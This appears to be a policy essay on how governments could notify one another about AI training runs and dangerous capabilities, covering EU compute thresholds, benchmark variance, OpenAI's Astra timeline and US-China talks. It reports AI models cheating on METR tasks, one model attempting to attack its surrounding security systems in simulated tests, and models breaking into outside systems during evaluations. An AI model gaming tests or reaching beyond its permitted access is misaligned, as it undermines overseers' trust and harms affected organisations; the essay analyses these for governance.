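The EU's AI Act already contains an activity trigger for large training runs, although it requires companies to notify the European Commission rather than governments to notify one another. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models on record, once the total compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission, starting from the day the model meets the threshold or the day "it becomes known that it will be met".

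A company can usually know this before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips. The compute of a run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and training achieves 40% of that speed. The cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so it reaches 10^25 FLOP after about two weeks and 10^26 after about 145 days. If the company waited until the model had passed 10^25 and then took the full two weeks allowed for giving notice, the notice would arrive about four weeks into the run.

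The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to estimate a model's total training compute before the main run starts, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. A company whose estimate falls short must keep tracking the total, because further training of the same model adds to it.

The notice can be very short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the company calculated it. The company has to discuss the model's abilities only if it wants to argue that the presumption is wrong, and it should then supply test results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The company bears the burden of proof, and its other duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot escape those duties by arguing that its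 safeguards make a highly capable model safe. If the Commission accepts the company's argument and the facts later change substantially, the company must notify again.

A company that does not notify the Commission may still be discovered. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission has opened a whistleblower tool and is supported by a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can alert the Commission to a model, and the Commission can then designate it as presenting "systemic risk", the legal category for the most advanced models, without waiting for the company to notify it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

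The rule has gaps that would matter more between rival states. It applies to models that companies put on the EU market. Internal use counts only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that trained a powerful model only for its own research might owe no notice, and a foreign army's model would never reach the market. Companies also have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

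A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. Much less training on hacking problems could improve that dangerous skill without triggering a new notice.

### How a compute threshold ages

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It uses compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose would not be feasible. But the proxy becomes less accurate as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

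Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. They come from work by Ho and colleagues and by Scher. If a capability first took C₀ and the annual factor is r, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

The table applies this formula to a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold.

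| Annual improvement | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

With a threefold annual improvement, the EU rule would still cover the capability after two years, but only barely. With a sixfold improvement, a developer could by then reach the capability with little more than a quarter of the threshold compute. With a 60-fold improvement, the training run would fall below 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose.

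Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI development. The higher estimates make his case more urgent, but a threshold of 10^25 would not last long even under the lowest estimate.

As a fixed compute threshold ages, it is more likely to miss followers than the leader. The first developer to reach a new capability will often use one of the largest training runs of its time, which the threshold would still catch. A competitor that reaches the same capability two years later may need too little compute to trigger a notice. A compute trigger may therefore work tolerably well for warning of a new capability but poorly for counting how many countries have it.

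Even the leading developer may not need a record amount of compute to train a new model. In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, an American AI company, had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its earlier model GPT-4.5. A rule that required developers to announce only training runs larger than any before would not have covered GPT-5.

Some improvements need no new training. Daley points out that a reasoning model can gain abilities when its developer lets it use more computation on each problem. Better tools can also help. Neither change adds to training compute, so a model could cross a capability threshold months after its only notice, or without ever having required one.

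Drafters could lower the threshold regularly, but to keep pace with a sixfold annual improvement they would have to divide it by 36 every two years. Each cut would bring in more ordinary models. The European Commission may change the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". But rival governments would have to negotiate every change, and members of the Hague Code have struggled even to define which launches need a notice.

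The EU's underlying legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time, so the required level rises as the best models improve. But a relative test could stop covering a model that can break into protected networks once better models appear, even though it is still dangerous. States would also find the comparison difficult to make if one of them kept its best model secret.

### One model, several scores

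A threshold based on a skill doesn't become obsolete when training gets cheaper, but someone has to measure the skill, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, carries out its actions and manages the record of its earlier work. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing that record. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99%.

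If an agreement had set a threshold at 80%, Astra would have crossed it with only one of the two harnesses. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation treats its result as the like-for-like figure. But a rival worried about what a model can do would care more about how it performs with the best software available.

Scoring rules can make even more difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, a figure of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the figure. METR did not consider the results robust. The highest figure is at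 least 23 times the lowest, whereas the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests concerned an uncertainty factor of about two.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that material about the test problems might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, in a program that runs code inside web browsers. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

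Those results are for Astra with the access that OpenAI gives to approved security specialists, not with its normal settings. With so few problems, luck can also affect the score. A model that could solve half of all comparable problems would score between 30% and 70% on about 96% of random sets of 20. If an agreement set the threshold at 60%, whether a model reached it could therefore depend on which of two equally hard sets was used.

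*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagree on the best methods for assessing AI risk. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. The paper favors assessing the whole AI system, including its tools and surrounding software, because the model alone does not determine the risk. To base a notice on such an assessment, governments would need to agree on the harness, the computing budget, the treatment of cheating and the access settings. They could also test a reference model already known to both sides, much as the superpowers planned to use explosions of known yield for calibration.

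A capability test also does not measure how a model tends to behave. OpenAI ran simulated tests in which its models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the better hacker, never did. These results come from the company that made both models. Other governments would have learned about Astra's skill from a notice that it had crossed a threshold, but not about this difference in behavior.

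### Internal use and release

Developers can use a model for months without releasing it. Barnett argues that a model capable of automating AI research could speed up progress just by running inside a company. A notice at release might come long after that speedup had begun.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a company's internal use of a model. Barnett estimates that training an advanced model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that only a few can run it afterwards. A data centre running a secret model can look just like one running a public model. Other governments would depend on company records, employees and their own spies.

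The start of internal use is also hard to define. Developers run a model constantly while training and testing it, so a notice for every run would be pointless. A more practical trigger would be the first use with tools that let the model execute code or reach other computers. OpenAI's own rules already treat such use separately. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, after previously requiring it only for certain training and evaluations. Drafters could instead choose the first use for AI research, but then they would have to decide whether fixing a line of code for a researcher counts.

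A release is much easier to date, but a public launch can happen in stages. OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations first and limited its most advanced hacking functions to a smaller group of testers. A treaty would have to specify whether giving ten trusted companies access counts as a release.

Foreign governments can test a released model themselves, but they may not find everything it can do. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help. A foreign tester who got only refusals might wrongly conclude that the model lacked hacking skills, when good safeguards had kept it from using them.

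If the developer publishes the model's files, outsiders can examine the model more thoroughly, but anyone can also copy it. No government can then reliably confirm that every copy has been deleted. A notice on the day of release would give other states no time to prepare.

### Which Astra date should have counted?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for dangerous capabilities, defines a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

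The public record for Astra in 2026 gives several possible dates for a notice:

- **2 August:** OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026).
- **7 August:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.
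- **28 August:** It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had held back while it tightened safety and security.
- **1 September:** It designated Astra as Critical after more tests and expert assessments.
- **3 September:** It began the rollout, a date recorded in the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with the model, confirmed that it was the company's first at the Critical level.

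A trigger based on planned training would have produced the earliest notice. Astra was already in training when OpenAI paused some of its work after the July Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models broke into an outside company's systems during an evaluation. But a notice sent before the run could have given only the planned compute and perhaps a forecast of the model's abilities, not the results of the August tests.

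The formal designation on 1 September was much more informative, but it came only two days before the rollout began. That would have left defenders in other countries little time to look for weaknesses in power stations or banks. A trigger on 7 August would have given them 27 days.

Even the August date is inexact. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company wrote that it had reached its conclusion "last night", but its later post gives 7 August as the date of the decision. A two-week deadline could allow for the difference, but a 24-hour deadline might not, as with Iran's first production of 60% enriched uranium.

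The main objection to using the August date is that "cannot rule out" is a low standard. A cautious company might apply it to many models that later proved harmless, and other governments would learn to ignore the notices. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion in this case, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such early judgements are right.

The August date still seems best for a first notice, because OpenAI thought the evidence strong enough to stop some work and tighten security. Other governments would have had similar reasons to prepare. A short follow-up on 1 September could then have confirmed the crossing, or withdrawn the warning if the later tests had been reassuring.

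Foreign governments could read OpenAI's announcement on the day it appeared. But a treaty could not rely on every company, or any military laboratory, to publish such findings. If the duty to notify began when a company tightened security for a suspected capability, a company could avoid foreign attention by delaying those precautions.

### Reasons not to test

If only a positive test result triggers a notice, a developer has a reason to avoid testing. The developer could postpone the evaluation, leave a dangerous capability out of it, or stop after a few weak attempts. Its government might also prefer not to know, because a notice could show a rival how far ahead the country is.

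These tactics would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreements about method, since experts have not agreed on a standard. A company could test a model without tools and sincerely believe this was the fairest measure. It could also record strong results as research findings without deciding whether they met the official threshold.

Companies still have commercial reasons to test for many skills. They want to know how well their models write software so that they can sell them, and good programming tests may also reveal hacking ability. They also need tests to decide which safeguards a model requires. OpenAI tested Astra repeatedly and published an unwelcome result, but it did so under its own policy, before any agreement required such results to be sent to a rival government.

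An agreement could set a date for testing, such as 30 days after the main training run ends and before anyone uses the model with tools. It could also presume that a large model has crossed the threshold until adequate tests show otherwise, so a developer that skipped the tests would have to give notice. EU law similarly presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is highly capable unless the company proves otherwise.

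Reversing the presumption gives developers a new reason to run weak tests, because they now benefit from finding nothing. A developer that must show its model cannot break into protected networks might give the model one attempt at each task, even though ten attempts would reveal the skill. The agreement would therefore need a minimum standard for accepting a negative result, and ideally testers whom the developer had not chosen. Models below the compute level would still not have to be tested.

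### Combining triggers

Compute and test results fail in different ways, so an agreement could use both. How it joined them would matter a great deal.

In an invented example, developers train 20 models above the compute level in a year, and four of them cross a capability threshold. Another model, trained below that level, also crosses it. Testing detects four of the five crossings but misses one of the four large models.

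| Rule for sending a notice | Notices | Models past the threshold that a notice mentions | Crossings the recipient learns about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above the level | 20 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Test shows a crossing | 4 | 4 of 5 | 4 |
| Both conditions met | 3 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Either condition met, one notice per model | 21 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| Notice for compute, then a second notice for a crossing at any size | 24 | 5 of 5 | 4 |

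Requiring both conditions keeps the number of notices low but misses any model that either trigger alone would miss, which in the example means the small model and the one whose test failed. Accepting either condition covers every model in the example, but the recipient would not know from a single notice about a large run whether the model later crossed the threshold.

The two-notice rule does best here, but it requires more messages. Sixteen of the 20 early notices concern models that never cross the threshold. This may not be a serious fault, since most missile launch notices also concern harmless tests, and routine messages help recipients learn what is normal. The early notice would also let the recipient ask about a specific model if no test result followed.

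However, two dated notices would reveal more about how fast developers were working than a single notice would. Daley suggests that the leader in a race might refuse such an exchange if it expected a lasting advantage from its lead. Governments could reveal less by reporting compute in broad ranges, as the superpowers did with planned nuclear yields.

The compute notice would also become less useful as efficiency improved. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, more and more dangerous models would resemble the fifth one in the example, and other states would learn of them only if someone had tested them. Developers would then have to be required to test smaller models too, perhaps chosen by their results on ordinary programming tasks, which are easier to measure than the ability to break into a protected network.

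## Proposals for governments to notify one another about AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither has announced a duty to tell the other about a large training run or a dangerous test result. Researchers have proposed such duties, often as part of larger plans to restrain AI development. Some of the usual objections to AI arms control apply only to those restraints, but others also apply to notification.

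### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September, the day Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington, a White House fact sheet announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (quoted in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

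China published its own list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry described a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue". The two governments gave much the same account but used different names for the technology.

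China's commerce ministry added that the two sides had agreed on the dialogue during trade talks from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led those talks, would also lead the dialogue and had already held a first session. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* cites the US administration in describing the November talks as the first. The White House's phrase "next exchange" fits the Chinese account better.

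Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he described a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

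A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Staffing matters because the dialogue belongs to a trade mechanism, and a warning about an AI model that can hack could get stuck in a finance ministry, as Norway's rocket notice did in Russia's foreign ministry. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff.

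### Would a capability crossing count?

Both governments mention only incidents when they describe the channel, and neither has publicly defined "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

The specialists VOA interviewed had similar events in mind. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research.

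Unexpected behaviour in a laboratory is the closest of these to crossing a capability threshold. But routine tests can also reveal that a model has crossed one, as they did when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The July break-in at Hugging Face was clearly an incident, but the United States might have had no duty to tell China about it unless it affected Chinese systems.

On the public evidence, the channel covers only incidents. Triolo said the two governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, but he was referring to the severity of an incident. The testing practices that Bessent wants to exchange are methods rather than test results. Exchanging them could still lead towards notification about capabilities, because the governments must measure hacking skill the same way to agree on when a model has crossed a threshold.

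Bessent has mentioned wider topics for later discussions, which according to Yeni Şafak include AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. An agreement on the second topic might require governments to warn each other when criminals obtain a dangerous model, but it would not necessarily require them to report when one of their own companies first builds such a model.

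Notifying the other government about capabilities before an incident could make the incident channel more useful. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government could assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. China would find it easier to believe that a break-in was an accident if it already knew that an American company was testing a model able to attack networks by itself. That knowledge could also make a deliberate attack seem more feasible, so the notice would help most if it explained how the company was containing the model.

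### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel, the dialogue or any duty to notify.

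The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

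VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. The superpowers had trouble with a similar arrangement in 1974, an oral understanding about "slight" breaches of the nuclear test limit that did not define "slight". Officials may also have held the November round of the AI dialogue without publishing its results, but the leaders' public remarks added nothing about capability thresholds.

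Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow, but he still saw value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations again. Washington and Moscow kept exchanging launch notices through worse disputes, but they did so under a separate agreement with defined events and deadlines, which the AI channel does not yet have.

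### What a government knows about its companies

Private companies train and test many of the leading models, so a government can declare only what the companies tell it or what it finds out for itself. Triolo therefore thinks that before the United States and China could notify each other, each would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

A capability notice would depend on such a system even more than an incident notice does. The victim of a break-in may discover it without the developer's help. Australia, for example, announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. But if a private test reveals that a model has a new hacking skill, the company's staff may be the only people who know.

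Each step in the chain also takes time. Suppose a law gave a company two weeks to report a suspected threshold crossing, as the EU rule does for training compute, and officials then took a week to check the report and get approval to send it abroad. The notice would go out on day 21. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities, so other governments would have had six days' warning instead of 27.

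Negotiators could reduce this problem if the agreement required each state to pass a law that makes its developers report within a fixed period and punishes false reports. A rival could not see the reports, but it could read the law and notice if the other government never passed it or later repealed it. The law would also give officials the authority to demand information from developers, which many officials lack over laboratories when they fill in the biological weapons forms.

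A government could also state in its notice where the information came from, such as a company's own test, a government test or an unverified report. A government that passed on a company's mistake would then not have lied. But a dishonest government could encourage a company to supply false information and then blame the company for the false notice.

Domestic politics may prevent the first step. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. His support for joint guardrails suggests some flexibility, but it would be hard to win political backing for requiring companies to report results that the government will share with China.

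This objection also applies to limits on AI, though less strongly to limits on computing, which a government can enforce partly by tracking chips and electricity, without knowing what a model can do. But a government cannot issue an accurate notice about a capability that nobody has reported to it.

### Notice as a request for permission

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a private American research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. "Superintelligence" here means AI that far surpasses human abilities. No government has adopted the plan, and Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

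The staged plan includes prior notice of large training runs and deployments. In the full agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would also ban the largest runs. The agreement's rules for training compute resemble the superpowers' rules for nuclear tests, which let each side inspect or measure many of the other's explosions well below the legal limit.

| AI training compute | Proposed rule | Planned yield of a nuclear test | Rule under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
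|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No advance report | 35 kilotons or less | Normally no foreign inspection |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance and accept monitoring | Above 35 and up to 150 kilotons | Announce in advance and accept inspection or measurement |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Above 150 kilotons | Banned |

The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP. The EU's notification rule begins at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which this agreement would ban training, so notices under the agreement would concern models that are small by today's standards.

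A state would send each report to a technical body run by the coalition instead of directly to its rivals. The report would include the training code and an estimate of the compute. The body could monitor the training run and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. This is much closer to applying for a permit than to giving notice of a missile launch, which the recipients have no power to stop.

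To check the reports, the coalition would track AI chips and move any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the reporting level of 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach the ban at 10^24, assuming each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40% of that speed.

A developer could therefore use an unregistered group of chips to carry out a small training run without reporting it, but breaking the ban this way would be very slow. Breaking it faster would take more chips, which would have to be registered. This makes the ban easier to check than the duty to report, at least while developers need so much computation. Training methods that need less computation would weaken both the ban and the duty to report.

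### Cheaters and weapons that nobody can count

Dodge and Hochberg, two critics of AI arms control, argue that it would favour cheaters. Under a ban like the one above, a country that stops training large models loses ground to one that continues in secret. A year of secret training may give the cheater a year's lead in a technology with many military uses, and the honest country may not find out until it is too late to catch up.

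If a rival cheats, an honest country loses less under a duty to notify than under a limit on AI development, because it can keep developing AI at full speed. It gives up some secrecy while the cheat keeps its own. The main remaining danger is that it might take the cheat's silence as evidence that no dangerous model exists. Governments can avoid that mistake by watching the rival as closely as before and giving its silence almost no weight until other evidence contradicts it.

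The honest side can also limit its losses by stopping its own notices once it finds a serious omission in the other side's. A country that has dismantled data centres or abandoned a training run cannot recover as quickly. However, repeated one-sided notices could reveal a good deal before anyone discovered the cheating, especially how fast the honest side's developers were improving their models.

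Dodge and Hochberg's second objection is that AI is not a weapon that inspectors can count. This is a strong argument against limiting how many AI systems each country may own. A warhead is a single object, but a developer can copy a model's files thousands of times, and one copy may be harmless in a school but dangerous when used by a military hacking unit.

Supporters of limits can answer that inspectors would count chips instead of models, as Scher and his colleagues propose. A notice avoids most of the problem by announcing an event, such as the start of a training run or the first test result above a threshold, so nobody needs to know how many copies of the model exist. Governments similarly exchanged the planned yields of nuclear tests without having to count warheads.

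Governments would also need to define what counts as a single model when requiring notices. A company may improve a model every few weeks and give each version a new name, or keep the old name through large changes. If every version required a notice, governments could miss the important ones among trivial updates. A company could avoid a rule that covered only new names by never changing the name. A workable rule might require another notice when a version crosses a further threshold or when the compute added since the last notice exceeds a fixed amount.

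### Exchanging capability updates

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, makes a more modest proposal that governments update each other on AI capabilities. Barnett also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so his support for sharing information is not independent of Scher's plan. But governments could exchange these updates without agreeing to a ban.

An update, unlike a notice about a particular model, can describe a country's overall position. Each government might report the hardest hacking task that its developers' models can perform, without naming a company or model. This would reveal less about individual firms and more about the country, and would help a recipient that mainly wants to know whether its defences are out of date.

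Fixed dates would make a missed update obvious but could delay important news. If governments exchanged updates on 1 July and 1 October, they would not have to report OpenAI's 7 August warning about Astra, its designation of the model as Critical on 1 September or the start of the rollout on 3 September until the October update. A scheduled exchange would therefore need a separate rule for urgent changes.

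The government receiving an update could check some of its claims by testing released models. If the sender claimed that no model could carry out a certain attack, and a public model from the sender's country then did so, the recipient could raise that specific discrepancy. The recipient could not check claims about unreleased models this way. Its simplest response to a false or missing update would be to withhold its own, although both governments would then know less.

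A country that believes it is ahead has a reason to refuse the exchange, because it would usually be warning a rival that has nothing similar to report. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share the American technological lead with China. This objection applies to notification as much as to limits on AI, and its strength depends on how sure the leading country is that it will stay ahead.

Suppose p is the chance that the rival crosses the next threshold first. Let b be the value to a government of the rival's warning in that case, and c the cost of warning the rival if the government crosses first. Considering only the first notice, the exchange benefits the government on average if

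p × b > (1 − p) × c

If p is 0.1, the benefit of receiving the rival's warning must be more than nine times the harm from giving one. If p is 0.4, it must be only more than 1.5 times the harm. A government confident of its lead may therefore see no point in an agreement that looks attractive to a government in a close race. McGuire believes the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up, so the two governments may estimate p very differently.

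The formula leaves out the second notice, which the slower country sends when it crosses the same threshold. From that notice, the leading country learns that its rival has acquired a dangerous capability and that its own networks may face a new kind of attack. Even a country that expected to reach every threshold first might want this information.

The United States may also lose less by notifying (a lower c) than the objection assumes, because American companies publish so much. OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra on its website, so a government notice on the same day would have given China almost no new information. A country whose developers publish less would lose more. China could object that capability updates would show American intelligence where to look, and it may object to launch notices for the same reason.

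Chan is more hopeful. He told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China. But a leading country gives up little by talking, and Chan also considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A confident government might welcome a discussion of risks and still refuse to report its best results.

### Monitored training runs and the problem of better monitors

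Daley's *Proving the Negative*, also from August 2026, considers agreements under which states would declare their training runs and let others monitor them. A training run, rather than a test result, would trigger the declaration. The chips would also have to be monitored, because a declaration alone cannot rule out an undeclared run. This monitoring would produce short reports showing the other side whether the computation complied with the agreement.

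Daley argues that more accurate monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, building on Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. The following levels of monitoring illustrate the difficulty.

| What the monitors receive | What they could establish | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The monthly total of computation at each data centre | Whether the declared runs roughly explain the total | The size of the country's AI effort |
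| Chip activity hour by hour | Whether a long run took place outside the declared dates | When experiments begin, fail and restart |
| A record of every calculation | What each chip was doing | Training methods, and possibly the model itself |

Suppose both governments would accept hourly records, because monthly totals miss too many violations and complete records reveal too much. Engineers then build a cheaper monitoring device that can record every calculation. The device could make enforcement more reliable, but the monitored state may refuse it, even though it is technically better in every respect, because it can no longer be sure that its rival collects only hourly data.

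Daley's requirement of filterability is meant to solve this problem. In the example, the device could briefly record everything, check whether the activity matched the declared run, send out one word and erase the rest.

Both governments would then have to trust the device. The monitored state could build one that approves illegal runs, and the monitoring state could build one that secretly transmits the training methods. To make tampering harder, they could build several identical devices together, choose one at random for the data centre and let each side take others apart, although a skilful modification might go unnoticed. Even if neither side tampered with the device, its one-word answers would reveal something about the laboratory's pace.

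Some improvements in monitoring make agreement easier, even if Daley's argument is right. The missile-factory sensor under the 1987 treaty, for example, made monitoring safer. Instruments that establish a narrow fact more reliably make agreement easier, while those that collect more information of every kind may make it harder.

The problem is also less severe for a notification agreement than for a ban. If one undeclared run could give a violator a decisive advantage, monitors of a ban would have to find almost every run, which requires detailed records. A government that uses notices mainly to update its defences can tolerate some gaps. Two rivals could begin by exchanging monthly totals of computation and ask for explanations only when the declared runs did not account for a large amount of it.

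## One AI training run taken through a notification procedure

This worked example illustrates how much warning a notification agreement might give. A developer in state A trains a large AI model, and state A has to keep a rival, state B, informed. The numbers are invented, and the procedure is not a recommendation.

The two states have agreed to measure a model's hacking skill by the longest task it completes 80% of the time, with length counted in hours of an expert's work. They set the capability threshold at 160 hours, about a month's work. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar measure. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in AISI's test set would take an expert 12 hours, so the two states would first need much harder tests.

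### The rules and where they come from

1. By 1 December, state A forecasts how many training runs it expects in the next calendar year in each of two bands: 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and above 10^27.
2. At least 30 days before a run, it gives the start date, expected length and band.
3. The developer tests the model every 30 days during the run.
4. A lower reporting tier begins at 40 hours, a quarter of the capability threshold.
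5. State A reports any result of 40 hours or more within 48 hours, and says whether it has reached 160.
6. State A answers questions within 10 days.

The forecast follows the 1990 protocol on nuclear tests, except that it is due one month before the year begins instead of seven. AI developers know about large runs in advance but may change their plans at short notice, as OpenAI did when it held back a large run in August 2026. State A must report any change of plan at once, as the protocol also required.

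The protocol also required 200 days' notice of a test, so that foreign engineers could prepare. State B sends no engineers, so it needs less time. A forecast of a model's abilities would also become outdated over 200 days. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would grow about 2.6-fold in 200 days and by 16% in 30 days.

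The closest precedent for regular tests is the minimum number of yield measurements that the protocol guaranteed each year, although foreign engineers made those measurements and the developer runs its own tests. The agreement fixes the test dates because developers' own policies can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one policy for promising tests frequent enough to maintain a "safety buffer" without explaining how large the buffer is.

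The lower tier is modeled on the 35- and 50-kiloton triggers below the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. OpenAI's internal policy also has a level called High below Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, so a notice at High could have come about seven months before one at Critical.

The 48-hour limit comes from the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) quotes its rule that a state must reply within 48 hours when another state asks about unusual military activity. In the example, the 48 hours start with the test result, because state B cannot ask about a result it has not heard of. A company can work this fast. After several days of tests, OpenAI published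 its suspicion about Astra within a day of reaching it. But state A's government must also hear from the company in time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay to Astra. State A would therefore need a domestic reporting law, perhaps with a 24-hour deadline.

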